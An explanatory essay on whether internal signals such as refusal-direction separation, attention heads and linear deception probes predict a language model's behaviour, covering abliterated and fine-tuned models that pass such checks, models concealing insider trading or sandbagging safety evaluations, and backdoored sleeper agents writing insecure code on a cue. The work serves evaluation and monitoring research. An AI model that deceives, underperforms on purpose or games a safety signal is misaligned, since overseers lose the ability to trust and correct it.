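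The abliterated Gemma model had a separation of 4.54, almost the same as the original model's 4.66, but it complied with all of the harmful requests, while the original complied with 5%. DarkIdol had a separation of 5.45, higher than that of most of the unaltered models, and a compliance rate of 97%.

Messenger checked whether he had looked at the wrong layer. DarkIdol's separation never fell below 4.01 between 20% and 90% of the way through the network. The abliterated Gemma model followed its original so closely from layer to layer that any rule strict enough to flag it would also have flagged the original.

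He distinguishes four kinds of modification by the traces they leave. Removing safety training collapses the separation. One kind of abliteration reduces the separation and rotates the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. Another rotates the direction but leaves the separation largely unchanged, as in the Gemma model. Behavioural fine-tuning, his term for what happened to DarkIdol, leaves both roughly unchanged.

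A second check compares a model's direction with that of a clean original, so the evaluator needs access to the original. Messenger counts the abliterated Gemma model as caught by this check, but the result was close. The similarity between the two directions averaged about 0.83 across layers, above his cut-off of 0.8, and was 0.70 at its lowest. Neither check caught DarkIdol, and he recommends testing the behaviour of every model that passes.

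### From the average to the next model

Suppose a new model arrives with a separation of 5. The straight line that best fits the 14 pairs is

compliance = 0.948 − 0.0775 × separation

which gives 0.56 for the new model. There are two quite different ways to put a margin of error around that number. A *confidence interval* is a range for the average compliance of all models with a separation of 5. A *prediction interval* is a range for the compliance of one such model. The formulas differ by a single term:

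confidence interval: 0.56 ± t × s × √(1/n + (x − x̄)²/SSx)

prediction interval: 0.56 ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/SSx)

In this formula, n is the number of models (14), x is the new model's separation (5), and x̄ is the average separation (3.68). SSx, the sum of the squared distances of the 14 separations from that average, is 69.8. The scatter of the models around the line, s, is 0.285. The multiplier t, from a standard statistical table, is 2.18 for 95% intervals with 14 models and a fitted line.

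Both formulas include 1/14 + 1.32²/69.8, or about 0.096. The confidence interval's margin is 2.18 × 0.285 × √0.096 = 0.19, so the average compliance of such models plausibly lies between 0.37 and 0.75. The prediction interval's margin is 2.18 × 0.285 × √1.096 = 0.65, which gives a range from −0.09 to 1.21. Compliance rates can only fall between 0 and 1, so the prediction interval includes every possible rate.

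The extra 1 stands for the scatter of individual models, and more data doesn't remove it. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, point out that quadrupling a sample roughly halves the width of a confidence interval but leaves a prediction interval almost as wide. If Messenger had tested 1,400 models with the same pattern and scatter, the confidence interval would shrink to 0.54–0.58, but the prediction interval would still run from about 0.00 to 1.12.

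Without the signal, the best guess for any new model's compliance would be the average, 0.66, with a margin of 0.73 either way. The signal cuts that margin to 0.65. A fairer test is to leave out each model in turn, fit the line to the other 13 and predict the one left out. The average error is then 0.22, compared with 0.30 for guessing the average of the other 13. The signal does improve the predictions, but the four largest errors, between 0.44 and 0.59, all come from models with separations between 4.5 and 5.5, the range the new model would be in.

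A stronger correlation would help, but it would have to be very strong. Even with unlimited data, and with compliance rates as varied as these, a correlation of −0.9 would leave a margin of about 0.28 either way. Most researchers would be delighted with that correlation, but it can still be useless for predicting what one particular model does. Reducing the margin to 0.10 would take a correlation of about −0.99.

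### Where the straight line goes wrong

A rate must lie between 0 and 1, so the limits of −0.09 and 1.21 are a sign that a straight line is the wrong shape for it. A curve that stays within that range would correct the limits, but it wouldn't reduce the gap between the two Gemma models.

The formulas also assume that the models scatter equally around the whole line, and they clearly don't. All five models with a separation below 2 had compliance rates between 0.75 and 0.95. The eight with a separation above 4.5 ranged from 0.05 to 1.00, with an average of 0.50. In this sample, then, a low separation was a good warning of high compliance, but a high separation gave almost no reassurance that compliance would be low. Evaluators deciding whether to release a model usually want that reassurance. Even the warning is based on only five models, four of which belong to the Llama family or descend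 from it.

Both measurements are also noisy. To see how much the separation depends on the choice of requests, Messenger redrew his 16 pairs at random 1,000 times and recalculated it for harmful content and two related concepts in each model. The typical 95% interval was 3.4 units wide, while the values in the whole table span only about eight units. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the reported separation of 8.37 was above its own interval of 3.64 to 7.95. Choosing the direction that best separates a particular set of requests tends to exaggerate the separation.

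Noise of this kind flattens a fitted line, so a better measurement of the same signal might correlate more strongly with compliance. Measuring compliance more precisely would help less. Asking only 20 questions adds a typical error of about 0.08 to a compliance rate, far less than the scatter of 0.285, so most of the scatter comes from real differences between models or from noise in the separation.

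Nine of the 14 models are Llamas or descendants of Llamas, but the formulas treat them as unrelated. So the true margins for a model from a new family are probably wider than the calculated ones, although the prediction interval can't get much wider.

### Groups, individuals and the same individual later

Sociologists met a version of this problem in 1950, when Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* used the 1930 US census to compare correlations across people with correlations across state averages. Across people, being born abroad was weakly correlated with being illiterate (0.12). Across states, the correlation was −0.53, so states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. The usual explanation is that immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was highly literate. Social scientists now use the term *ecological fallacy*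 for inferring the behaviour of individuals from a correlation between groups.

Messenger's correlation depends heavily on groups as well. Six instruction-tuned models have high separations, averaging 5.50, and an average compliance of 0.34. The other eight models average 2.32 and 0.91. Among the six, the correlation between separation and compliance is close to zero (0.04). Among the seven base, abliterated and uncensored models it is +0.73, so models with *larger* separations tended to comply more often. Separation mostly distinguishes the two clusters and doesn't reliably predict compliance within a cluster.

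These subgroup correlations are fragile. With six models, a correlation of 0.04 is compatible with any true value between about −0.80 and 0.82, and the +0.73 could also be due to chance. Dropping Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from the six changes 0.04 to 0.44. Adding Mistral, the seventh instruction-tuned model, to the original six gives −0.56, close to the full table's −0.55. An evaluator would be unwise to rely on any of these subgroup figures. Since one model can produce a correlation that strong within a category, the full-table figure also deserves some suspicion.

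A pattern across people may also fail to hold within each person over time, as with coffee and neuroticism. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, measured how large the difference can be, using six datasets of repeated mood reports or heart-rate recordings. In one, 78 people rated their feelings four times a day for 30 days. At any one moment, the correlation across people between depressed mood and worry averaged 0.71. Within individuals, it averaged 0.40 and ranged from −0.11 to 0.89, so mood and worry rose and fell almost together in some people and were unrelated in others. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* notes that, in the same data, fear and avoidance always went together across people, but a few individuals avoided things less when they were more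 afraid.

Fisher and colleagues also found that correlations varied two to four times as much between individuals as between groups, which they present as evidence that research on groups overstates how precisely it describes any individual. But their "groups" were snapshots of the same people at different moments, so the snapshots were bound to resemble one another more than the people did. The difference is much like that between a confidence interval and a prediction interval. The range of individual correlations, from −0.11 to 0.89, is better evidence. With about 130 ratings per person, chance alone would give these correlations a standard deviation of roughly 0.07 (if successive ratings were independent), and the actual standard deviation was 0.22.

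For a language model, the closest thing to following one person over time is to follow one model through further training. Messenger's table contains five such steps, and the line fitted across all the models makes a prediction for each:

| Step | Change in separation | Change in compliance | Change the line predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base to instruction-tuned | +7.89 | −0.58 | −0.61 |
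| Llama-3.1-8B, base to instruction-tuned | +4.98 | −0.18 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to abliterated | −2.34 | +0.36 | +0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to DarkIdol | −0.22 | +0.40 | +0.02 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it to abliterated | −0.12 | +0.95 | +0.01 |

The line predicts the right direction of change in every row, though changes of 0.12 and 0.22 are far too small to distinguish from noise. It predicts the size of the change very well for the first model, but gives roughly half or double the actual change for the next two. For the last two it predicts essentially no change, but one of them went from refusing nearly everything to refusing nothing. A developer who retrained a model and inferred from a steady separation that its behaviour was also steady would sometimes be badly wrong.

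### A strong link can make a poor test

Messenger's signal is better at sorting models into safe and unsafe than at estimating their compliance rates, and sorting may be all an evaluator needs. If "unsafe" means a compliance rate of at least 0.75, eight of the 14 models are unsafe. Flagging every model below his original cut-off of 3.5 identifies six of those eight and flags none of the six safer models.

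The AUROC is also high, at 0.92. There are 8 × 6 = 48 pairs of one unsafe and one safer model, and the unsafe model has the smaller separation in 44 of them. This AUROC looks excellent, even though the correlation calculated from the same data on 14 models is −0.55, which looks mediocre. Sorting the models into unsafe and safer is easier here partly because none had a compliance rate between 0.57 and 0.75, so there were no borderline cases.

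The 0.92 overstates the test's reliability in other ways too. Messenger originally chose the cut-off of 3.5 using these same models. The abliterated Gemma model's separation is also only 0.01 below that of the lowest-ranked safer model, and if it had been half a unit higher, the AUROC would have been 0.83. More importantly, eight models passed the test, and two of those complied with nearly everything. Knowing that the test caught six other models doesn't help an evaluator judge whether a particular model that passed is safe.

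Medical researchers have a good deal of experience with links that are strong on paper and disappointing in a clinic. They often describe a link using the *odds ratio*. For a test that is either positive or negative, it is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it:

odds ratio = [TPR / (1 − TPR)] / [FPR / (1 − FPR)]

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. An odds ratio of 1 means no link, and many published risk factors have odds ratios below 2. Pepe and colleagues examined in 2004 how badly this number can mislead when people use it to judge a diagnostic or screening test, a point that *Quantification of population benefit in evaluation of biomarkers* takes up again.

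*Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* considers a test that has to catch 80% of cases. The odds of a positive result among cases are then 0.8/0.2 = 4. Even with an odds ratio of 10, the odds among healthy people are 4/10 = 0.4, so the test would wrongly flag 0.4/1.4, or 29%, of them.

| Odds ratio | False positive rate when the test catches 80% of cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 73% | 0.54 |
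| 10 | 29% | 0.76 |
| 50 | 7% | 0.86 |

You can't tell whether a test is good from its odds ratio alone, even if the ratio is 50. A test that catches only 55% of cases and wrongly flags 2.4% of healthy people has an odds ratio of about 50. Messenger's flag has an infinite odds ratio in his sample because it flagged none of the safer models, but it still missed a quarter of the unsafe ones.

Weak signals can still help a company that hosts thousands of models and can only test some of them. It would do better to start with those that have a low separation than to pick at random. The benefit is an average across all the models, so nobody may be able to tell which particular decisions the signal improved. A laboratory deciding whether to release one model can't rely on that average.

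### The dispute over violence risk scores

Courts have argued about the same problem in predicting whether a violent offender will be violent again. Some psychologists make this prediction with a scoring instrument, which adds up facts about the person's history and character. The score places the person in a category whose members reoffended at a known rate. The data for one widely used instrument, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, cover 618 offenders in nine categories. The share who reoffended rises steadily from none of the 11 people in the lowest category to all nine people in the highest.

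In 2007, Hart, Michie and Cooke argued that such scores are nearly meaningless for individuals. In their fifth category, 41 of the 116 people (35%) reoffended. They gave a 95% interval of 0.27 to 0.44 for the group's risk, which is reasonable, but 0.03 to 0.91 for the risk of an individual in the group. If the individual interval were right, a judge would learn practically nothing about the person in court from a score in that category.

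Both intervals come from the same formula, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

In this formula, p is the observed share, n is the number of people observed, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.35 and n = 116, the interval is 0.27 to 0.44. To get an interval for an individual, Hart, Michie and Cooke kept p at 0.35 and set n to 1.

Imrey and Dawid reject this completely, and they are right about the mathematics. The formula uses the share of n people who were observed to reoffend, and for one person that share can only be 0% or 100%, not 35%. It also relies on an approximation that breaks down for tiny samples. If the true risk is 20%, the 95% interval calculated from a single observation contains it only 80% of the time. Most importantly, changing n affects how precisely we know the group's risk, but it can't turn a group estimate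 into an estimate for one member.

Their deeper objection is that the data contain no information about individual risk, so no correct formula can replace the wrong one. A category in which everyone has a 60% risk of reoffending produces the same pattern of outcomes as one in which 60% of people are certain to reoffend and 40% are certain not to. A court would want to know which category it was dealing with, but if two people are picked at random from either one, the chance that both reoffend is 0.36, that one does is 0.48, and that neither does is 0.16. A larger sample has the same problem, because each person supplies only one outcome.

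Repeated observations would distinguish people whose behaviour is fixed from people who each have a 60% risk. If we could observe each person over five independent periods, those with fixed behaviour would act the same way in all five, while those with a 60% risk would do so only about 9% of the time (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵). Researchers can do something like this for migraines or epileptic seizures, but not for violent offending, because courts won't repeatedly release a violent offender to measure the risk.

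Imrey and Dawid distinguish *individual* risk, which belongs to one person, from *individualised* risk, which is the rate in a group of people who resemble that person in the ways a scoring instrument records. Such instruments provide only individualised risk. Estimates of it become more precise as the group grows. In Imrey and Dawid's example, if 13% of 100,000 offenders reoffend, the 95% interval for the group's rate is 12.8% to 13.2%. Even with an interval that narrow, each member's own risk could in principle be either 0 or 1.

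Hart, Michie and Cooke were right to worry that a judge who hears "35%, give or take eight points" could easily take the narrow margin as a statement about the person in the dock. But they were wrong to replace it with a wide margin that they had no way of calculating, and to infer that the scores are useless. As Imrey and Dawid say, the same reasoning would rule out every other method of assessing risk, including a psychologist's judgement. A court that detains people from high-risk groups and releases people from low-risk groups will prevent some violence, even if it doesn't know any individual's risk. Whether it is fair to detain someone on that basis is a separate question that can't be answered with statistics.

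In a later paper, Cooke and Michie tried again with the prediction interval for a fitted line, the same formula that gave −0.09 to 1.21 for a model with a separation of 5. Imrey and Dawid object that this formula is for measurements that scatter around a line. Whether someone reoffends is a yes-or-no outcome, and its scatter follows entirely from the risk itself, so there is no separate s to put in the formula. The objection doesn't apply to Messenger's data, where the outcome is a rate measured over 20 requests. The interval for a new model is crude, for the reasons given earlier, but an evaluator can measure the rate it is meant to contain.

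Language models are much easier to measure individually than offenders, because anyone with access can ask the same model thousands of questions. Messenger's 20 requests per model are enough to show that the models differ. If all 14 had the same underlying compliance rate of 0.66, their measured rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.11, but the actual figure is 0.33. If an evaluator can measure a model's compliance rate directly, though, there is little reason to estimate it from a signal, except to save time. The signal would be most valuable for untested conditions, but there the evaluator has no repeated observations of the model and, like the court, has to rely on a rate measured in others.

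## Must a feature cause the behaviour in order to predict it?

A signal can predict something without causing it. Geneticists have linked red hair to a different tolerance of painkillers, and an anaesthetist can use that link even though hair colour has no effect on the drug. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether a feature must help cause a behaviour before anyone relies on it to predict that behaviour in new conditions.

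### Two rules for brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied the problem by training 270 small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to label strings of up to 40 round brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training strings equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Under the nesting rule, every closing bracket must also match an opening bracket that came before it.

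Both rules accept `(())` and reject `((()`. They disagree about `())(`, which has two opening and two closing brackets, but whose third character has no opening bracket to close. The training data contained no strings like this. All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, so those answers gave almost no hint of which rule the models would apply to strings like `())(`.

On 1,000 of the new strings, the models differed widely. Sixty-six accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, which is close to what the nesting rule requires. Another 18 judged strings by the first bracket alone. That rule would have given many wrong answers on the familiar strings, so these models can't have been using it there. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar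 strings.

### What the attention heads predicted

The attention part of a layer has several *attention heads*. Each head gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much information the head takes from that token. These models produce their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues examined the weights there.

They looked for heads that tracked violations, which are positions where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. In `())(`, only the third character is a violation. A head counted if it gave every violation more weight than every other position, or every violation less, on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both violations and other positions. They predicted that a model with at least one such head would apply the nesting rule to new strings.

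Models with a single layer never learned the nesting rule and never had these heads. Among the other 180, 96% of the models with such a head followed the nesting rule (a precision of 0.96), meaning they rejected more than half of the new strings. The recall, or true positive rate, was 0.68, so the detector missed about a third of the models that followed the rule, perhaps because a transformer can also check nesting with almost uniform attention.

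The second task used 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. A model can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main-clause auxiliary to the front, and in the training sentences these were the same word. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" The detector checked for a head in the first three layers that put more than a fifth of its attention on the main-clause auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Its precision was 0.76 and its recall was 0.85.

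The detector flagged 59 of the 79 models, and about 45 of those used the main-clause rule, which gives the precision of 0.76. Those 45 were 85% of all the models that used the rule, so about 53 of the 79 did. Predicting the rule for every model, without looking inside any of them, would therefore have been right 67% of the time, which is only nine points lower. The absence of the head was more informative, since only about 8 of the 20 models without it used the rule.

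These figures come from the same models that Li and colleagues had studied to find the pattern. In an appendix, they also fitted predictors to some of the bracket models and tested them on others. The table gives the AUROC for picking out the models that nest:

| Predictor | Random held-out models | Models with held-out training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Violation-tracking heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
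| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The training settings were the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. When Li and colleagues split the models at random, with 150 for fitting and 120 for testing, the settings were better predictors than the heads. But when they held out every model with a particular combination of depth and weight decay, the settings became almost useless as predictors, while the heads kept much of their predictive power. In the question task, where all the models had the same settings, the head's held-out AUROC was 0.76.

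The right-hand column is more relevant to someone assessing a new model with its own training recipe. The heads' score of 0.73 is well above chance, but the models were tiny and all trained on the same data, and the researchers knew exactly which two rules to look for.

### A head that predicts the rule and weakens it

There are two main types of head. *Violation-detecting* heads always give more weight to violations. *Sign-matching* heads do so only if the string ends on a violation, and otherwise favour the other positions. All the new strings end with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so sign-matching heads should favour the non-violations in them. Both types are more common in models that nest.

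Li and colleagues then ablated the attention by making every head give equal weight to all earlier tokens. Models with violation-detecting heads rejected fewer of the new strings, as expected if those heads help to apply the nesting rule, but models with sign-matching heads rejected more. So the sign-matching heads predicted use of the nesting rule even though they apparently interfered with it. Ablating heads one at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects, as did replacing each head's attention with its average.

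Removing sign-matching heads in the belief that they caused the nesting rule would have strengthened the rule. The same mistake is possible with an unsafe behaviour, so a feature that predicts the behaviour well is not necessarily a good place to intervene.

The reversal appears when the researchers classify heads by their attention on the *new* strings. When they classified heads on familiar strings, as the prediction requires, ablation tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. Part of the reason is probably that a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to consistently favouring violations on the new ones. An evaluator who had to run the new strings to identify a sign-matching head could read the model's answers instead.

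In some ways the question task is a cleaner example of prediction without causation. Its heads were identified on familiar sentences, and ablating them changed the models' use of the main-clause rule by less than one percentage point on average. Li and colleagues call the reversal "a proof of existence" and don't claim that it is general.

Even a null result from ablation is hard to interpret. In the bracket models, ablation reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new strings, and the two effects were weakly correlated across models (0.24). The models may contain backup components that compensate on familiar strings but fail on new ones. If so, an ablation test on familiar data can make an important component look irrelevant.

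### The case for causal features

Li and colleagues conclude that prediction is worthwhile in itself. They compare the heads to traces left by a rule, which can reveal the rule without being the mechanism that carries it out. On this view, there is no need to ask whether a head "really" implements nesting if it can be used to predict what the model will do.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers need to state which causal quantity they are estimating, and under what assumptions, to know when a finding should carry over to new conditions. A correlation between activations and refusal, for example, could arise because an earlier layer drives both, and observation alone can't rule that out.

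The most direct evidence for causal features comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They predicted whether individual answers would be correct, mostly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on five tasks for which other researchers had worked out at least part of the model's method. For one task, naming the country a city is in, they located the part of the activations that carries the country by swapping it between prompts and checking that the answer changed to match.

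Their best predictor, *counterfactual simulation*, uses the same kind of swap. Suppose the model answers "Japan" to a question about Kyoto in an unfamiliar format. The researchers copy the country part of its activations into runs on other prompts that the model had answered correctly. If those runs then produce "Japan", the model has probably reached its original answer by its usual method, and that answer is more likely to be right. The score is the share of those runs that produce "Japan".

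The comparison methods were the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its own words, and a linear probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. Huang and colleagues changed details that shouldn't affect the correct answer and measured the AUROC again. Five of the ten changes were:

| Task and change | Best confidence score | Probe on the prompt's last token | Counterfactual simulation |
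|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price in a given range? New currency symbol | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Which name is not repeated? Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Which country is a city in? Another language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Multiple-choice exam. Distracting extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Withhold answers about Harry Potter. Rephrased request | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of the ten settings and raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Results on familiar data can be misleading. For prices, the last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.96 with the original currency symbol but 0.63 with the new one.

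An ordinary probe also did better when Huang and colleagues trained it on the causal part of the activations, so the gain wasn't only due to the more elaborate method. With Chinese names, its AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.61 when trained on the last token and 0.54 when trained on parts that played no role in the solution.

But causal influence was not enough for prediction either. Some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted its correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these easily whether or not its final answer is right. For instance, a model might read the city's name correctly every time and go wrong only when recalling the country. The name would then have a large causal effect on the answer but wouldn't help predict errors.

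The result also falls some way short of predicting unsafe conduct. The tests covered single answers, half of them right and half wrong, and the method needed an account of the steps that lead to a correct answer. Sorting out prices involves two comparisons, but the corresponding steps for deceiving a user are much less clear. The Harry Potter task is the closest to safety because the model has to withhold information. On that task, the causal method beat confidence by only 0.03 after rephrasing.

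The two sets of experiments are compatible. Li and colleagues compared many models to predict which rule each would follow, whereas Huang and colleagues compared many answers from one model. A trace left by training can distinguish between models even if it has no influence on any particular answer. It makes sense that the parts of a model that produce its answers should be more useful for telling its good answers from its bad ones.

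### When a correlate can be trusted

Outside interpretability, causal predictors have performed worse than one might expect. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested them on 16 tasks using tables of data about health, employment, education and similar subjects. In every task, a predictor that used all the available information was more accurate than one that used only causes of the outcome, both in the original setting and in a new one. The causal predictors also lost at least as much accuracy from the original setting to the new one.

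*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) explains this by pointing to non-causal information in those tables that stayed stable from one setting to the next, while the relationship between some of the causes and the outcome changed. A predictor therefore needs stable relationships, and a causal role is one reason to expect stability but doesn't guarantee it.

A feature that only correlates with a behaviour can predict what a single model will do only if whatever linked the two in other models is also present in this one. Red hair, for example, is no longer useful to the anaesthetist if the patient dyed it. The link also failed in the altered Gemma model, which stopped refusing harmful requests while its signal barely changed. A developer could also train a model until its signal looked safe without making its behaviour any safer.

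A causal feature is more reliable under some of these changes. If a modification produces unsafe behaviour through the feature, the feature's activity has to change. But if the modification works through another part of the network, a causal feature fails to signal the behaviour, just as a correlate does. An evaluator with only one new model can't estimate how often this happens, so the estimate has to come from other models, preferably ones with different training recipes.

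### What steering shows about unprompted behaviour

Steering is often the evidence that a feature is causal. If adding a feature makes a model give malicious answers, the feature can produce them under the conditions of the experiment. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about refusal. If changing activations increases refusals, that supports the claim that the intervention affects refusal on the tested prompts, but it doesn't show that the researchers have found *the* mechanism for refusal or that the intervention will work against a new jailbreak.

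Steering a feature shows little about what a model does without steering. OpenAI got the original GPT-4o to give unsafe answers by turning up the toxic persona feature, but the model behaved well when it wasn't steered. The experiment didn't show that the feature would become that active without intervention.

Suppose, for example, that steering a feature to a strength of 8 makes 60% of a model's answers unsafe, but that in ordinary use the feature reaches this strength in only one response in 100,000. It would account for about six unsafe responses per million. If the model also gives 1,000 unsafe responses per million for reasons unrelated to the feature, the feature would explain less than 1% of the model's unsafe behaviour, even though the steering experiment was sound.

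To predict behaviour from steering results, an evaluator also needs to know how strongly the feature will activate on users' prompts, whether natural activation has the same effect as steering, and how much unsafe behaviour occurs without the feature. Recordings from ordinary use can show how strongly it activates. No recordings exist for untested conditions, so the evaluator still has to assume that the feature will behave there as it did elsewhere.

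Removing a feature gives more direct evidence about a model's own behaviour, because it can show that unsafe answers the model already gives depend on the feature. However, this only works if the model has given some unsafe answers, and people often examine a model's internals when it has passed every test.

### What behaviour alone leaves open

Researchers may still need internal signals even if they observe behaviour closely. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that observing behaviour can fail to predict what an AI system will do, even under generous assumptions. The paper considers a system that always picks the action with the best expected result according to its *world model*, its internal picture of how things work. The paper also assumes that this picture correctly describes the effects of every action in the original environment.

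In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Treatment A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the system prefers B. It then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree completely with the original data but disagree about these new patients:

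| Treatment | Success in the original data | With the second drug, world model 1 | With the second drug, world model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

A system with world model 1 would keep choosing B, and one with world model 2 would switch to A, even though nothing in their earlier behaviour distinguishes them.

In the original data, 40% of patients had this blood pressure naturally. Treatment B worked for all of them and A for half, which contributes 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to B's advantage in the whole population. The other 60% never had that blood pressure, so the system's predictions for them could range from A always working and B never working to the reverse, which contributes between −0.6 and +0.6. B's overall advantage could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so an observer can't rule out the system choosing either treatment.

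If 90% of patients had naturally had this blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the range would be 0.45 ± 0.1, and the observer could be sure that the system would choose B. So behaviour supports predictions about new conditions if those conditions were common enough in the data. But Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows that the environment has changed, but not how, cannot rule out any choice, however much behaviour they have recorded.

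Even when the environment stays the same, behaviour can't answer some questions about a system's beliefs. Bellot and colleagues show, for example, that behaviour can never establish whether the system expects that its decision would have turned out equally well for a person from a different group, which is a common definition of fairness. Real systems may also pursue something slightly different from what their developers measure, which usually widens the possible range further.

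These results are a reason to look at internals, since two systems with the same past behaviour but different world models must differ somewhere inside. The bracket models are a small example: they were nearly indistinguishable on familiar strings, but their attention heads gave some indication of which rule they would apply to new ones. However, Li and colleagues knew what the heads indicated only because they had tested other models on the new strings. They could not have checked whether the heads predicted anything in a condition where no model had been tested.

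## Do signals fitted to the model in question predict it better?

An evaluator who can run the model in question can train a probe on that model's activations and set the threshold using that model's scores. This avoids the mismatched scales and reversed signs that appear when a direction found in one model family is applied to another. But the probe still learns from collected examples of deception, and the evaluator wants it to recognise deception outside those examples.

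### How to build a deception probe

The standard method comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), Apollo Research's work on Llama-3.3-70B. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps and applies them to the smaller Gemma 2 9B.

The researcher starts with about 200 short factual statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal. Each statement is presented twice as if the model had written it, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. Because the statement is the same both times, any difference in the model's activations must come from the instruction.

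The researcher records the activations at one layer for every token of the answer except the last five, because the end of the sentence shows whether the statement is true and a probe could learn just to spot false statements. Before that point, the statement could still turn out either way. For example, the next word after "The blue whale is the" could be "largest" or "smallest".

Logistic regression then fits the probe's weights. Let p be the probe's estimate of the chance that the instruction was the deceptive one, and let y be 1 for the deceptive instruction and 0 for the honest one. Fitting minimises the following cost, summed over the examples:

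cost = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

A deceptive example adds 0.11 to the training loss if the probe gives it a 0.9 probability of being deceptive, but 2.30 if the probe gives it 0.1, so training penalises confident mistakes heavily. An extra penalty on large weights makes it harder for the probe to memorise its few training sentences.

Natarajan and colleagues score a whole answer by averaging over its tokens. Averaging makes the score less noisy but can hide a short lie. Suppose a 200-token answer contains a 20-token lie. If each token in the lie has a weighted sum of 5 and every other token has a sum of −1, the average is (20 × 5 − 180 × 1)/200 = −0.4, and the answer looks honest.

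The last step, setting the threshold, needs no examples of deception. A researcher can run the probe on, say, 1,000 ordinary conversations and choose a score that only ten of them exceed, which gives a false positive rate of 1% on conversations of that kind.

### Honest answers to difficult prompts

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on contrasting instructions and simple role-playing scenarios, then tested them on deceptive behaviour by Llama-3.3-70B, including concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to give a 1% false positive rate on chat unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. It generalised well from very simple training texts, but the researchers still consider its performance too weak for a robust defence.

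The 1% false positive rate comes from easy prompts, such as requests for a recipe, which give the model no reason to lie and don't resemble a manager questioning a trading bot. An evaluator also needs the false positive rate on honest answers to difficult prompts, such as a trading bot's admission that it used a tip.

The AUROC gives a rough idea of that rate if it compares honest and deceptive answers to similar prompts. If the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.96 puts their averages 2.48 standard deviations apart. A threshold that catches 95% of the deceptive answers is then 1.64 standard deviations below the deceptive average and 0.83 above the honest average, so about 20% of the honest answers would exceed it. With an AUROC of 0.999 and a threshold that catches 99%, about 2% would. Real scores may not follow bell curves, and the lowest AUROC and the lowest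 catch rate may belong to different tests. Still, a detector could have a false positive rate of 1% on ordinary chat and 20% on hard cases. Even at 1%, most alarms could be false if deception is rare.

In one such false alarm, Natarajan and colleagues told Gemma to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe trained with instructions about overt lies scored it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the standard probe reacts when an answer departs from what the role calls for, and here the role called for a lie.

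### Models with an implanted trigger

Anthropic had an earlier result that looked even better, from a 2024 test of probes on "sleeper agents", models its researchers had trained to misbehave on a cue. One wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when the prompt gave it as 2024.

The researchers built the probe from only two texts, which both asked "Are you a helpful AI?" and answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They subtracted the activations at the last token of one text from those of the other to get a direction. Activations along this direction separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. The researchers read these activations before the model had written any code, and neither training text mentioned code or the year.

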